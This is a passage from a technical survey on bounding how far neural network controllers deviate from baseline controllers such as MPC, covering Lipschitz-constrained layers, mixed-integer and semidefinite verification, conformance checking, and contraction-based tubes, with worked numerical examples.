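A designer can set a limit on L_π before training instead of measuring it afterward. The simplest way is weight projection. After each training step, the software rescales any weight matrix whose norm exceeds its share of the limit. For three layers and a limit of 25, each matrix may have a norm of up to 2.92, because 2.92³ ≈ 25. The limit then holds on the whole state space, regardless of how training went. Alsmeier and colleagues use a network projected this way in their reactor study.

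Projection limits the norm product rather than the Lipschitz constant, so it also excludes many networks with small Lipschitz constants. For example, the absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the network that computes it as relu(x) + relu(−x) has a norm product of 2. Splittgerber cites a proof that no ReLU network with a norm product below 2 can represent this function.

LipSDP's condition would exclude fewer networks, but it is convex only while the weights are fixed, and training changes them. Researchers have therefore designed layers that satisfy a limit for every value of their trainable parameters. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared four of them:

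- Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value.
- Almost orthogonal (AOL) layers rescale the columns of the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1.
- Cayley layers construct an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths.
- Sandwich layers place the activation function between two matrices that together satisfy a condition like LipSDP's. The separate weight matrices may then have norms above 1.

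All four layers have constant 1, and scaling the network's input and output sets the overall limit. Barbara and colleagues trained policies to play the video game Pong, where the score runs from −21 to 21 and a policy without a limit reached 20.1. The average scores were:

| Limit on L_π | Spectral normalization | AOL | Cayley | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | −18.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
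| 10 | −19.4 | −16.9 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| 20 | −18.7 | −9.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 |

At a Lipschitz limit of 20, Cayley and Sandwich layers did not lower the Pong score, while policies with spectral normalization lost nearly every point. The steepest slope Barbara and colleagues could find in the spectrally normalized policies was about 6, less than a third of the limit. The Pong policies take images as input, so the scores are better evidence of how the layer types compare than of how much performance a controller with a few states would lose.

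Their other task, swinging up a pendulum, is closer to ordinary control. The best policy for it switches the torque abruptly, which a Lipschitz limit prevents. With Sandwich layers and a limit of 4, the reward was −157, compared with −153 without a limit. This policy kept the pendulum upright despite a 0.1-second delay that made the policy without a limit fail. A limit of 3 clearly reduced performance.

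Some methods only encourage small slopes. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, train walking robots with a penalty on policy slopes above a limit. The limit can differ between directions and is derived from how stiffly the robot may respond to a push. The penalty applies only at observations from training, and even there the policy may exceed the limit if the added reward outweighs the penalty. A designer would still have to compute the trained policy's Lipschitz constant to use it in a deviation bound.

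When the policy imitates a baseline, a limit below L₀ also causes deviation. Suppose the baseline's thrust changes by 20 N per unit of distance over a stretch of length 0.5, or 10 N in total. A policy with a limit of 10 can change its thrust by at most 5 N over the same stretch, so it must differ from the baseline by at least 2.5 N at one end or the other. In the drone example, that would be most of the tolerable 3 N, before counting any training error.

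## 2019 to 2026: Bounding the difference directly instead of adding two constants

Adding L_π and L₀ gives a loose bound on the deviation even when both constants are exact, because a trained imitator usually slopes the same way as its baseline. The two slopes largely cancel at each state, so analysing the difference e = π − π₀ as one function gives a tighter bound. In the scalar example of the first section, this lowered the constant from 4.2 to 1.08.

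Near the target, a good imitator and its baseline both have a slope close to the same gain K. Shrinking the region around the target can therefore reduce L_e almost to zero, but the two controllers' constants still add up to about 2‖K‖.

Subtracting the slopes requires knowing the baseline's slope at the same states as the network's. Linear feedback u = Kx has slope K everywhere, so a method that bounds the network's slope over a region can bound that slope minus K instead. For an MPC with a linear model, one can compute the slope from the KKT conditions. If only samples of the baseline are available, L_e has to be estimated.

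If the baseline is also a ReLU network, so is the difference, because it can be computed by running both networks on the same state and subtracting their outputs. Every method in the previous section therefore applies to it, including ExLipBaB, the branch-and-bound search from 2026. But not every method accounts for the cancellation between the two networks. Suppose the baseline is relu(x) − relu(x − 1) and the learned policy is 1.1 times that. Then L_e is 0.1, while the sum of the two constants is 2.1. On [−1, 2] all four neurons are undecided, and bound propagation treats them as switching independently, so it only bounds the slope of the difference between −2.1 and 2.1, which is no better than the sum. Splitting the interval at x = 0 and x = 1 leaves no neuron undecided and gives a bound of 0.1.

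### The exact deviation from an MPC

Fabiani and Goulart's *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* computes both the largest deviation and L_e for a ReLU network that imitates an MPC with a linear model. The method extends the mixed-integer program that finds L₀, which uses one binary variable per constraint of the MPC. The network adds one binary variable, β, per neuron. If a neuron's input v lies between −m and M, its output z satisfies

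z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ v + m(1 − β), z ≤ Mβ.

With β = 1 these inequalities force z = v, and with β = 0 they force z = 0, so they describe a ReLU exactly. The program feeds the same state x to both controllers and searches for the x at which their outputs differ most. A second program maximises the norm of the difference between the network's slope and the MPC's. On any one piece, the network's slope is the product of its weight matrices with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero.

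The first program also returns the state with the largest deviation. Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding that state to the training data if the deviation is too large. If the solver runs out of time, its current upper bound on the deviation is still valid.

Over a wide region, L_e is often large even when the deviation is tiny. In the one-state MPC from the section on L₀, the slope jumps from −0.2 to −1 at x = 1.25. Suppose a network matches this law except that its kink is at x = 1.26. Between the two kinks the slopes differ by 0.8, so L_e is 0.8, although the deviation never exceeds 0.008. Any network with no kink at 1.25 has an L_e of at least 0.4 around that point, half of the jump in slope. The sum of the constants is 2, so L_e still gives the tighter bound, but more training will not bring it close to zero.

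### Stability from two numbers

Fabiani and Goulart therefore use L_e only near the target, where no constraint is active and the MPC control law is linear. Farther from the target, they use the largest deviation, ε.

Let V be the MPC's optimal cost, and suppose that under the exact MPC each step multiplies V by at most a < 1. An input error of ε moves the next state by at most ‖B‖ε, which changes V by at most L_V‖B‖ε, where L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V. Hence

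V(next state) ≤ aV(x) + L_V‖B‖ε.

Let c be the largest value for which all states with V ≤ c satisfy the state limits. If ε is below (1 − a)c/(L_V‖B‖), a trajectory that starts in this set stays in it, and V falls until it is close to L_V‖B‖ε/(1 − a). The network then keeps the state near the target, but a bound of ε alone does not guarantee that the state converges to the target, because an error of size ε might persist there.

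Close to the target, L_e limits the error to L_e‖x‖, provided that both controllers return the same input at the target. The error then vanishes along with the distance. Suppose that under the linear feedback an initial distance shrinks to at most sλᵏ times its value after k steps, with λ < 1. With the network in the loop, the factor is at most s(λ + s‖B‖L_e)ᵏ, so the state converges if

L_e < (1 − λ)/(s‖B‖).

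The paper's own limit has −λ ln λ in place of 1 − λ, which is a little stricter.

The scalar plant x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.2u shows the two stages. With the sampled bound of ε = 0.482, the next state has magnitude at most 0.7|x| + 0.0964, so after finitely many steps the state is within 0.33 of the target. On that interval L_e is 0.2, so the next state has magnitude at most (0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2)|x| = 0.74|x|, and the state converges to zero. The two constants still sum to 4.2 on the same interval, which gives a factor of 1.54. Because this factor exceeds 1, the summed bound does not prove convergence.

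A trained network rarely outputs exactly the right control input at the target. Subtracting its error at the target from its output at every state corrects this, leaves L_e unchanged, and at most doubles ε.

Fabiani and Goulart tested the method on chains of two to four masses joined by springs and dampers. These plants have four to eight states and up to three inputs, each between −1 and 1. The MPC planned five steps ahead, and each network learned from 20,000 samples. The computations ran on a laptop, with deviations measured in the maximum norm:

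| Case | Neurons (hidden layers) | Largest deviation | Tolerance | Time | L_e near target | Limit on L_e | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 (2) | 0.002 | 1.52 | 13 s | 0.17 | 0.19 | 8 s |
| b | 42 (2) | 0.007 | 1.78 | 225 s | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.8 s |
| c | 73 (2) | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1,179 s | 1.49 | 0.14 | 278 s |
| d | 62 (2) | 0.009 | 0.72 | 825 s | 0.04 | 0.12 | 43 s |
| e | 62 (2) | 0.007 | 0.71 | 1,083 s | 0.001 | 0.12 | 36 s |
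| f | 63 (3) | 0.031 | 0.47 | 2,126 s | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1,371 s |

All six networks met the tolerance, and four also met the limit on L_e. The other two, c and f, worked just as well in simulation, with an average cost about 0.001% above the MPC's. Computing the explicit MPC law took 122 seconds for case a and 810 seconds for case b, and did not finish within an hour for the rest. Adding inputs slowed the method much more than adding states did.

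The tolerances are less reliable than the deviations, because the mixed-integer program finds the deviation exactly, while the paper estimates c and L_V numerically. An underestimate of L_V makes the tolerance too large. The plants are also easy to stabilize, since masses with dampers come to rest without control. A tolerance of 1.78 is close to 2, the largest possible difference between two permitted inputs.

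### Testing the baseline's cost instead of the size of the error

In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn compare a candidate policy that takes little computation with a stable baseline, without using L_e. Their framework works for any two policies that can be described with linear inequalities and binary variables. These include ReLU networks, MPC with a linear model, clipping, and networks with a small optimisation problem as one of their layers.

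One of their tests combines the exact deviation with a robust MPC, as Hertneck and colleagues did in 2018, but proves the deviation bound instead of checking it on random trajectories. The plant is a DC-DC power converter with two states, current and voltage, and its input is a duty cycle between 0 and 1. The robust MPC plans 20 steps ahead and tolerates input errors of up to 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, trained on 5,000 samples, deviates from the MPC by at most 0.073, so it is safe from every state at which the MPC has a plan.

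Their other test needs no robust baseline. It checks whether the baseline's optimal cost falls at every step when the candidate chooses the input. The solver searches for a state where the cost does not fall, and if there is none, the cost serves as a Lyapunov function for the candidate. This program contains the MPC problem twice, once for the present state and once for the next. Its objective is a difference of two quadratic costs, which is harder to optimize than a linear objective.

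For the same converter with an ordinary MPC, a small network deviated by as much as 0.24, almost a quarter of the input range, and still passed. A deviation that pushes the state towards the target does no harm, but a bound on size treats it the same as a harmful deviation of equal size. The network ran on a cheap microcontroller, which computed each input in at most 27.5 microseconds.

The argument about where this second guarantee applies has a gap. The paper concludes that trajectories never leave the set of states from which the candidate leads to a state where the MPC has a plan. But the next state may have a plan while the one after it has none. A cautious user can choose a level of the baseline's cost below which every state's next state has a plan. Since the cost falls at each step, trajectories that start below that level stay there.

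Schwan and colleagues also ran Fabiani and Goulart's test on a double integrator, with networks of one to four hidden layers and up to 30 neurons per layer. They estimated that the tolerance for reaching some neighbourhood of the target was 0.1673, and the larger networks met it. For convergence to the target, the tolerance fell to 0.0010 and the limit on L_e was 0.0436. No network met that tolerance, and L_e was generally orders of magnitude above its limit. The direct test proved convergence for many of the networks, including some too small to meet even the tolerance of 0.1673. The networks were trained on only 1,000 samples, compared with 20,000 in Fabiani and Goulart's experiments, which partly explains the contrast with the four successes in the table. The result still suggests that ordinary training does not easily produce a small L_e.

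Solving times grew exponentially with the number of layers and neurons. For networks with up to six layers of 100 neurons, the paper plots solving times on a scale from 1 to 10,000 seconds, with the solver running on 32 processor threads. A longer MPC horizon also slowed the solver, because it adds constraints and each constraint adds a binary variable. For the larger networks, the direct test was faster than computing the worst deviation, although the direct test has a harder objective.

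### A bound without binary variables

Drummond and colleagues avoid the exponential search by describing each controller through inequalities that its output must satisfy, much as LipSDP does for a single network. For all states in a box, they prove a bound of the form

‖π(x) − π₀(x)‖² ≤ γ_x‖x‖² + γ.

Here γ_x limits how fast the squared deviation grows away from the target, and γ allows for a deviation at the target itself. A semidefinite program searches for multipliers that combine the inequalities into such a bound. Unlike the mixed-integer programs, the method also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh.

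The inequalities for the MPC express two facts. The planned inputs respect their limits, and the plan costs no more than one in which every input is zero. The one-state MPC, without its state limits, shows how a proof works. Its objective is 5u² + 2xu plus a term without u, and its best input is −0.2x. Let the network return exactly −0.2x. For any input u,

(u + 0.2x)² = 0.2(5u² + 2xu) + 0.04x².

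The left side is the squared deviation if the MPC returns u. The bracket on the right is the cost of u minus the cost of a zero input, so it is at most 0 for the MPC. The squared deviation is therefore at most 0.04x², which gives γ_x = 0.04 and γ = 0.

This proves that the deviation is at most 0.2|x|, although the two controllers are identical and the true deviation is zero. The bound has this problem in general because a plan of zero inputs satisfies both facts that the proof uses about the MPC. The proof must therefore cover a baseline that always outputs zero, and the deviation from that baseline is the network's own output. The bound cannot be smaller than that output, however well the network imitates the MPC, so matching slopes in the two controllers do not cancel. The KKT conditions would rule out the zero plan. They consist of linear equations, linear inequalities and products of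 two variables, so a tighter semidefinite program could include them.

The paper's example is a plant with two states, a horizon of ten steps and inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. Drummond and colleagues trained ten networks for each of five sizes, from 3 to 100 neurons in one hidden layer. γ was 0 every time, as expected when both controllers return zero at the target. For small networks, γ_x was fairly close to the largest value found by sampling, but the gap widened for larger ones. They attribute the wider gap to the growing number of neurons that the inequalities describe only loosely. Better imitation probably also contributes, because it reduces the true deviation without reducing the network's output. The paper gives no solving times.

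### Linear bounds against Lipschitz bounds

Bound propagation can bound the deviation over a region more directly than a Lipschitz constant, even L_e. It encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the state, and subtracting a linear baseline from both gives a range for the deviation itself. A Lipschitz bound is computed as if the deviation grew at its maximum rate all the way from the reference state to the edge of the region.

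Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, apply this to networks that never had a baseline. They extract a linear feedback K from the network, using either its slope at the target or the average of the two linear bounds. If K stabilises the plant, it can serve as the baseline, and the deviation is the network's output minus K's. They then look for a region that the state cannot leave, given the range of the deviation there and a bounded disturbance at every step.

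For the scalar plant, the deviation of −2.2 tanh x from −2x is at most 0.324 on [−1, 1], while the bound from L_e = 1.08 reaches 1.08 at the endpoints. If a disturbance of size w also moves the state at each step, the interval is invariant when 0.7 + 0.2ε + w ≤ 1, where ε is the bound on the deviation. Using the range bound, ε = 0.324, allows w up to 0.235, while using the Lipschitz bound, ε = 1.08, allows only 0.084. Wang and colleagues prove that the conditions of their own test hold whenever the Lipschitz test succeeds.

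The experiment used a cart that balances a pole, controlled by a ReLU network with 16 neurons per hidden layer. An adversary could alter the measured angle of the pole at every step. The Lipschitz test certified the linearised system for alterations of up to 0.014 degrees. When the pole could tilt by up to 0.7 degrees, the linear bounds certified alterations 5.3 times as large, about 0.074 degrees. The Lipschitz constant came from sampling and may have been too low, which would have made the Lipschitz test look better than it was.

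The same experiment shows that random tests can greatly underestimate the worst-case tilt. With alterations of up to 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random disturbances tilted the pole by at most 0.073 degrees, while a sequence designed to excite the loop's resonance tilted it by 0.44 degrees.

Linear bounds do not need a continuous policy. Wang and colleagues certified a network whose output they had rounded to discrete levels, though they guaranteed only that the state stays bounded, which is weaker than convergence to the target. L_e remains useful for a sampled-set bound because it covers the gaps between samples without a separate range for each gap.

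### Two networks in two different states

All the bounds so far compare the controllers at the same state. If two copies of a plant start together under different controllers, they are already in different states after one step. Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, define a comparison that allows for this. Two controllers are (L, ε)-conformant on a set if

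‖π(x) − π₀(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ + ε for all states x and y in the set.

Setting x = y shows that ε bounds the deviation. Unlike L_e, the slope L accounts for the change in a single controller between the two states, so if the deviation is at most ε, setting L to the smaller of L_π and L₀ is always enough.

The intended use is retraining. If an engineer has proved a network safe with some margin, and a retrained version keeps the plant within that margin of the old trajectory, the new version is safe too. For a linear plant, the states after k steps differ by at most

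‖B‖ε(qᵏ − 1)/(q − 1), with q = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L.

To check conformance, Habeeb and colleagues merge the networks into one that takes both states and returns two numbers, the distance between the states and the distance between the outputs. This needs only ReLUs, because |a − b| = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a). An existing verification tool then searches for a pair of states that violates the inequality. The merged network has twice as many inputs as either original because it compares different states.

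The tests used networks with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, trained on a two-state rocket-landing problem. The tool usually found violations within seconds. Proving conformance took longer, and the time increased with network size. For eight pairs of smaller networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the tool settled each case within a second.

With L = 1 and ε = 2, the bound on the rocket's state difference after ten steps was 3.2. For a modified plant with q = 0.901 instead of 1.101, it was 1.3. Over 100 steps, the formula gives about 30,000 for the original plant and 2.0 for the modified one. The actual differences were always smaller than the bounds, which are loose for the same reason as the Torino group's exponential bound.

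### Estimating L_e for a learned model

When one of the two functions is a physical system, there are no weights or KKT conditions to analyse, and L_e has to come from samples. Knuth and colleagues use the statistical estimate described earlier for the difference between a robot's true dynamics and a learned model of them. The sampled-set bound, ε = ε_D + L_eδ, then limits the model's error, and they use it to decide where a planner may trust the model. The trusted domain is a union of balls of radius r around the training samples, leaving out samples with unusually large errors. The real system lands within ε of each planned state, so the planner has to keep a margin of ε inside the domain. A single nearby sample can guarantee this margin only if r is larger than ε. Since the covering radius is at most r, it is enough that

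L_e < 1 and r > (largest error at the samples)/(1 − L_e).

The sum of two constants could not meet this condition. In the paper's quadrotor model, the next state is the current state plus a term proportional to the input. With zero input, the next state equals the current one, so the Lipschitz constants of the true system and the model are each at least 1. Their sum is at least 2, but the estimate of L_e was about 0.2.

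Each constant in the experiments carried a confidence of 97.5%, and the observed errors stayed within ε:

| System | Training samples | Estimated L_e, with margin | ε | Largest tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with two states | 9,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor, six states | 9 million | 0.216 | 0.134 | about 0.01 |
| Robot arm, seven joints | 2,475 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 |

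These tracking errors are for a feedback law that steers the system back to the plan at each step. This law requires at least as many inputs as states. A planner that ignored the trusted domain had tracking errors of up to 15.2 on the first plant, and its plan for the quadrotor ended in a collision.

A small number of samples was enough for the arm because they lay close to a few expert trajectories, so the trusted domain was narrow. But L_e was estimated from only 275 further samples, in a space of seven joint angles and seven inputs.

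### When to add the constants anyway

Adding the two constants remains the practical choice when the network doesn't exist yet. A designer can fix L_π in advance through the architecture and compute how densely to sample the baseline, while L_e is known only after training. If every retrained version stays within the same limit on L_π, the sum also remains usable and only the sample error has to be measured again, whereas L_e requires a new joint analysis each time.

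For a nonlinear MPC, there is little alternative to adding the two constants, because the exact programs and Drummond and colleagues' method all need a linear model. L₀ is then usually estimated from samples, and one could estimate L_e from the same samples and get a smaller number. The sum is still safer if L_π is certified, because an estimate of L_e can miss narrow spikes in the network's output.

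For a plant with few states, the sum of the two constants may be good enough. The drone's constants add up to 45, which requires a grid of about three million points. At 42 milliseconds per MPC solution, computing the baseline's inputs takes about 35 hours on one processor. If L_e were 9, the grid would need only 120,000 points and the computation would take an hour and a half, but a designer may prefer waiting 35 hours to proving that L_e is 9. With more states, using L_e saves far more samples, and the proof becomes worth the effort.

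## 2021 to 2026: Tubes that stay bounded because the baseline corrects errors

A deviation bound limits the difference between the two control inputs, but safety limits usually apply to states. The open-loop tube from 2018 uses only the plant's own Lipschitz constant. For the unstable plant x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.2u with ε = 0.482, its radius grows from 1.54 after ten steps to 15.9 after thirty. The radius stops growing if the tube also accounts for the baseline's corrections.

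Run one copy of the plant with the learned policy and another with the baseline u = −2x, both from the same state. Let x and y be their states, z = x − y the gap between them, and e the signed difference between the two controllers' outputs at x. Then

x⁺ = 0.7x + 0.2e, y⁺ = 0.7y, and so z⁺ = 0.7z + 0.2e.

Each step adds at most 0.2 × 0.482 = 0.0964 to the gap, but it also removes 30% of the gap that was already there. After n steps,

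|z| ≤ 0.0964 (1 + 0.7 + … + 0.7ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.0964 (1 − 0.7ⁿ)/0.3.

The radius is 0.31 after ten steps and never exceeds 0.0964/0.3, or about 0.32. The bound on e holds only between −1 and 1, but the state stays in that range by the earlier invariance argument. The tube is still conservative, since the actual gap from x = 1 peaks at 0.068 after two steps.

The same derivation works for any plant. Adding and subtracting f(x, π₀(x)) gives

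x⁺ − y⁺ = [f(x, π(x)) − f(x, π₀(x))] + [f(x, π₀(x)) − f(y, π₀(y))].

The first bracket is at most L_{f,u}ε, and the second is at most ρ‖x − y‖, where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the baseline's closed-loop map, which takes each state to the next under π₀. If ρ is below 1, the gap never exceeds L_{f,u}ε/(1 − ρ).

ρ has to be derived from the whole closed loop. Here it is 0.7, whereas the Torino group's method, which adds separate constants, gives a factor of 1.5.

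### Choosing a distance that shrinks

Even with a good baseline, ρ is often above 1 in the ordinary Euclidean distance. Take two copies of the drone under the hand-made baseline from the first section, and ignore drag. If their altitudes differ by p and their speeds by v, then

p⁺ = p + 0.05v and v⁺ = −0.15p + 0.8v.

Suppose the drones are 1 m apart and have the same speed. After one step, their speeds differ by 0.15 m/s, but they are still 1 m apart because thrust changes speed before position. The Euclidean distance between their states has grown from 1 to 1.011. In the worst case it grows by a factor of 1.017 per step, so a tube based on this distance grows exponentially.

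The gap does die out, however, and two combinations of p and v show it:

(3p + v)⁺ = 0.95(3p + v) and (p + v)⁺ = 0.85(p + v).

If one drone's thrust is wrong by up to 3 N, 3p + v and p + v each change by up to 0.15 more per step. So |3p + v| never exceeds 0.15/0.05 = 3, and |p + v| never exceeds 0.15/0.15 = 1. The altitudes therefore never differ by more than 2 m, or the speeds by more than 3 m/s. The true worst cases are 1.0 m and 1.2 m/s. Without feedback, they are 3.0 m and 4.4 m/s after 29 steps.

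A metric generalises this change of coordinates. It is a matrix M that gives a small displacement δ the length √(δᵀMδ). For the drone, the squared length (3p + v)² + (p + v)² is given by the matrix M with rows (10, 4) and (4, 2). In a nonlinear system M may vary with the state, and the distance between two states is then the length of the shortest path between them.

A closed loop is contracting at rate α on a region if the length of every small displacement there shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). In continuous time, the condition is

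dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ≤ −2αM,

where J is the matrix of slopes of the closed loop's rate of change. The inequality means that the left side minus the right side has no positive eigenvalue.

Continuous-time systems need such a condition because a Lipschitz constant doesn't show whether gaps between trajectories shrink or grow. They shrink under dx/dt = −x and grow under dx/dt = x, yet both systems have the constant 1. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) includes the bound that follows from the Lipschitz constant alone, and this bound grows exponentially even when the baseline is excellent. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (Mestres, Cortés and Sontag, 2025) notes that a contracting baseline permits stronger bounds on the trajectories than one that is only Lipschitz.

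### Constant and proportional errors

The main result of Tsukamoto and colleagues on learned controllers concerns a baseline that follows a target trajectory x_d exactly when nothing disturbs it. They measure the learning error by its effect on the state's rate of change, and assume that its size is at most

a + b‖x − x_d‖.

The constant a covers errors that persist on the target trajectory, and b covers errors that grow with distance from it. A disturbance adds at most d to the rate of change. The eigenvalues of the metric lie between m and m̄ everywhere.

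Let V be the metric distance between x and x_d. Contraction reduces V at a rate of at least αV, while the error and the disturbance increase it by at most √m̄ (a + b‖x − x_d‖ + d). Since ‖x − x_d‖ is at most V/√m,

dV/dt ≤ −α′V + √m̄ (a + d), with α′ = α − b√(m̄/m).

If α′ is positive, solving this inequality and converting back to Euclidean distance gives

‖x(t) − x_d(t)‖ ≤ (V(0)/√m) e^(−α′t) + ((a + d)/α′) √(m̄/m) (1 − e^(−α′t)).

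The proportional error b reduces the contraction rate from α to α′. The initial gap shrinks at this slower rate, and the tube settles at a radius of (a + d)√(m̄/m)/α′, which is zero if there is no constant error or disturbance.

The argument fails when b√(m̄/m) is α or more. The error could then push the state away from the target as fast as the baseline pulls it back, and the inequality no longer limits the gap. The real system may still be stable, since the square root, which is 5.8 for the drone's metric above, is a worst-case factor.

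Both parts of the error come from the bound from one state, x_d, with constant L_e. The term a is the deviation at x_d times the plant's sensitivity to its input, and b is L_e times the same sensitivity. A designer can also put the whole deviation bound ε into a and set b to zero, which leads to the 0.32 above.

Neither choice is always better. In the scalar example L_e is 1.08, so the proportional error raises the factor per step from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.08 = 0.916. Along the baseline's trajectory from x = 1, the deviation is at most 0.324, so the radius is 0.2 × 0.324/0.084 = 0.77, more than twice 0.32. But if the target is to rest at zero, where the two controllers agree, the constant part vanishes, and every state in the interval converges to zero because the factor is below 1.

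The theorem assumes the error bound, which often has weaker support than the theorem itself. Tsukamoto and colleagues suggest establishing it with the sampled-set bound that uses L_π + L₀. A shorter paper, *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues, 2021), relies instead on the observation that networks generalize well to unseen data similar to their training data. A guarantee based on this observation is empirical, even if the rest of the proof is rigorous.

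Their own controllers reduce the constant part by design. At sampled states, an offline convex optimisation finds the metric that minimises the tube's final radius for a given contraction rate. A network then learns this metric. In the simplest version, the controller takes the target's input and subtracts x − x_d multiplied by a gain computed from the learned metric. An error in the metric therefore changes the input only in proportion to the distance from the target, and has no effect on the target itself.

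### Policies learned from noisy measurements

Al Makdah and colleagues prove the geometric bound with ρ for policies learned from an expert's demonstrations, and extend it to errors in measuring the state. If the measured state is off by up to ζ, the policy's input differs from the expert's input at the true state by at most ε + L_πζ. In the scalar example, a measurement error of 0.05 raises the input error from 0.482 to 0.482 + 2.2 × 0.05 = 0.592 and the tube's radius from 0.32 to 0.39.

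The theorem also covers experts whose closed loop has a ρ above 1. In that case it relies on the expert bringing every state to the target, as the Torino group did in 2009. It also requires assumptions about the cost function that the expert minimises, which demonstrations alone do not reveal.

A second theorem bounds how much the learned policy's cost exceeds the expert's. For small deviations, this bound is proportional to ε. The bound on the extra cost caused by measurement errors grows with L_π, so limiting the policy's slope makes it less sensitive to noise. However, a limit below the expert's slope also makes the policy less accurate.

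The simulated vehicle shows both effects. The policy that copied the expert tracked its path less well with measurement errors of up to 0.5 than with exact measurements. The policy whose Lipschitz constant was capped at 0.1 tracked poorly in both cases, but the noise hardly affected it. This lower sensitivity to noise does not make the capped policy safer. The expert's constant is 0.51, so on the training region, a ball of radius 2, the capped policy must deviate from the expert by at least 0.41 × 2 = 0.82 somewhere. Its total input error in the theorem is therefore at least 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.87, compared with 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.26 for the exact copy.

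### Training a network to contract

The tubes so far require a contracting baseline, but one can instead train the network so that its own closed loop contracts. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, do this for a simulated quadrotor whose ten state variables are three position coordinates, three velocity components, the thrust and three angles. They train a policy and a metric together, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and prove the contraction condition at every state in a ten-dimensional box.

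The proof uses bound propagation, which gives an interval for every entry of the 10 × 10 matrix in the contraction condition. The condition must hold for every matrix whose entries lie within these intervals. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of upper and lower limits, more than 10³⁰, but a theorem about interval matrices reduces the number of checks to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which a graphics processor can do in parallel.

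Harapanahalli and colleagues tightened these intervals by rewriting the condition so that fewer quantities appear in it more than once. In a scalar example, the usual form gave a range from −5.75 to 1.5, and the rewritten form gave one from −5 to 0. The condition requires a value of at most zero, so only the rewritten form proves contraction.

The training loss includes this check, and a loss of zero is a proof. Training started with a box 1% of the final size and enlarged it whenever the loss reached zero, dividing each box into 100 parts by roll and pitch. The final box allows positions within 10 m of the centre in each direction, velocities up to 5 m/s, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, yaw up to 90 degrees, and thrust within a third of its hovering value. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified rate is 0.1 per second, and the eigenvalues of the metric lie between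 1 and 50.

To follow a feasible trajectory x′ with inputs u′, the controller applies

π(x) − π(x′) + u′.

On the trajectory this equals u′, so the constant part of the error is zero. The trajectory could come from a planner or a simulation of a baseline controller. The formula requires a metric that satisfies an extra condition on how the inputs enter the plant. For the quadrotor, a metric that depends only on position and velocity is enough.

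If a tube of radius R around x′, measured in the metric, lies inside the certified box, any trajectory that starts in the tube approaches x′ at the certified rate. Since metric distances are hard to compute, the paper also gives a simpler test that uses Euclidean distance. If every state within R̄ of x′ lies inside the box, the guarantee covers trajectories that start within R̄/√50 (about 0.14R̄) of x′.

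This test certifies only a small set of starting states for the quadrotor. Around a level hover at the centre of the box, the limits on roll and pitch restrict R̄ to 0.39 radians, so the start must be within 0.056 of the hover state. If the velocities, angles and thrust all match the hover state, the position can be off by at most 5.6 cm. The set is this small partly because the Euclidean ball treats a metre and a radian as equal. In simulation, the group drew 100 starts from the whole box, and the controller brought the quadrotor to the trajectory even when its state left the box on the way.

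The slow rate and wide eigenvalue range also limit how much error the certificate allows. In the formula of Tsukamoto and colleagues, the rate and eigenvalue range together multiply a constant error by √50/0.1 ≈ 71 to give the final radius. An error that moves the state by 0.005 per second would give a final radius of 0.35, nearly all of the 0.39 available.

### Keeping close to a reference model

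Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, compare a neural controller on an uncertain plant with a trusted controller on a linear reference model. They split the difference between the two inputs in the opposite way to the derivation above:

π(x) − π₀(y) = [π(x) − π(y)] + [π(y) − π₀(y)].

The last bracket is the deviation at the reference state y, so the deviation matters only along the reference trajectory. The first bracket is the network's slope times the gap. The learned policy, rather than the baseline, now has to correct the gap, and the analysis must cover every slope the network can have on the region.

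They describe the plant's uncertainty through integral quadratic constraints, inequalities that the input and output of an unknown component satisfy when added up over time. LipSDP's inequality for a neuron's slope is a simple relative of these. A solver then combines the inequalities into a bound γ on the gap between the outputs:

‖output gap‖ ≤ γ √(‖reference signal‖² + ‖reference state‖²).

Here the double bars denote the square root of the integral of the squared signal over all time. The constraints can describe time delays as well as nonlinearities, but neither case study includes a delay.

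One case study uses a single-joint arm and a controller with 13 hidden neurons. The uncertain part is the difference between gravity's true pull, proportional to sin θ, and its linear approximation. The reported γ is 0.040. The paper uses this value to draw a band that is supposed to contain the arm's angle at every moment, but a small integrated error does not guarantee a small error at every moment. For example, an error of 1 radian that lasts 0.0001 seconds has an integrated size of only 0.01. A second theorem does bound the largest error at any moment, but the case studies give no values for that bound.

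The arm's published numbers are also inconsistent. Near the rest position, gravity pulls the arm back with an acceleration of 10 per radian, but the network's published derivatives imply that its torque pushes the arm away at 11.2 per radian. With these values the rest position would be unstable and no finite γ could hold, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

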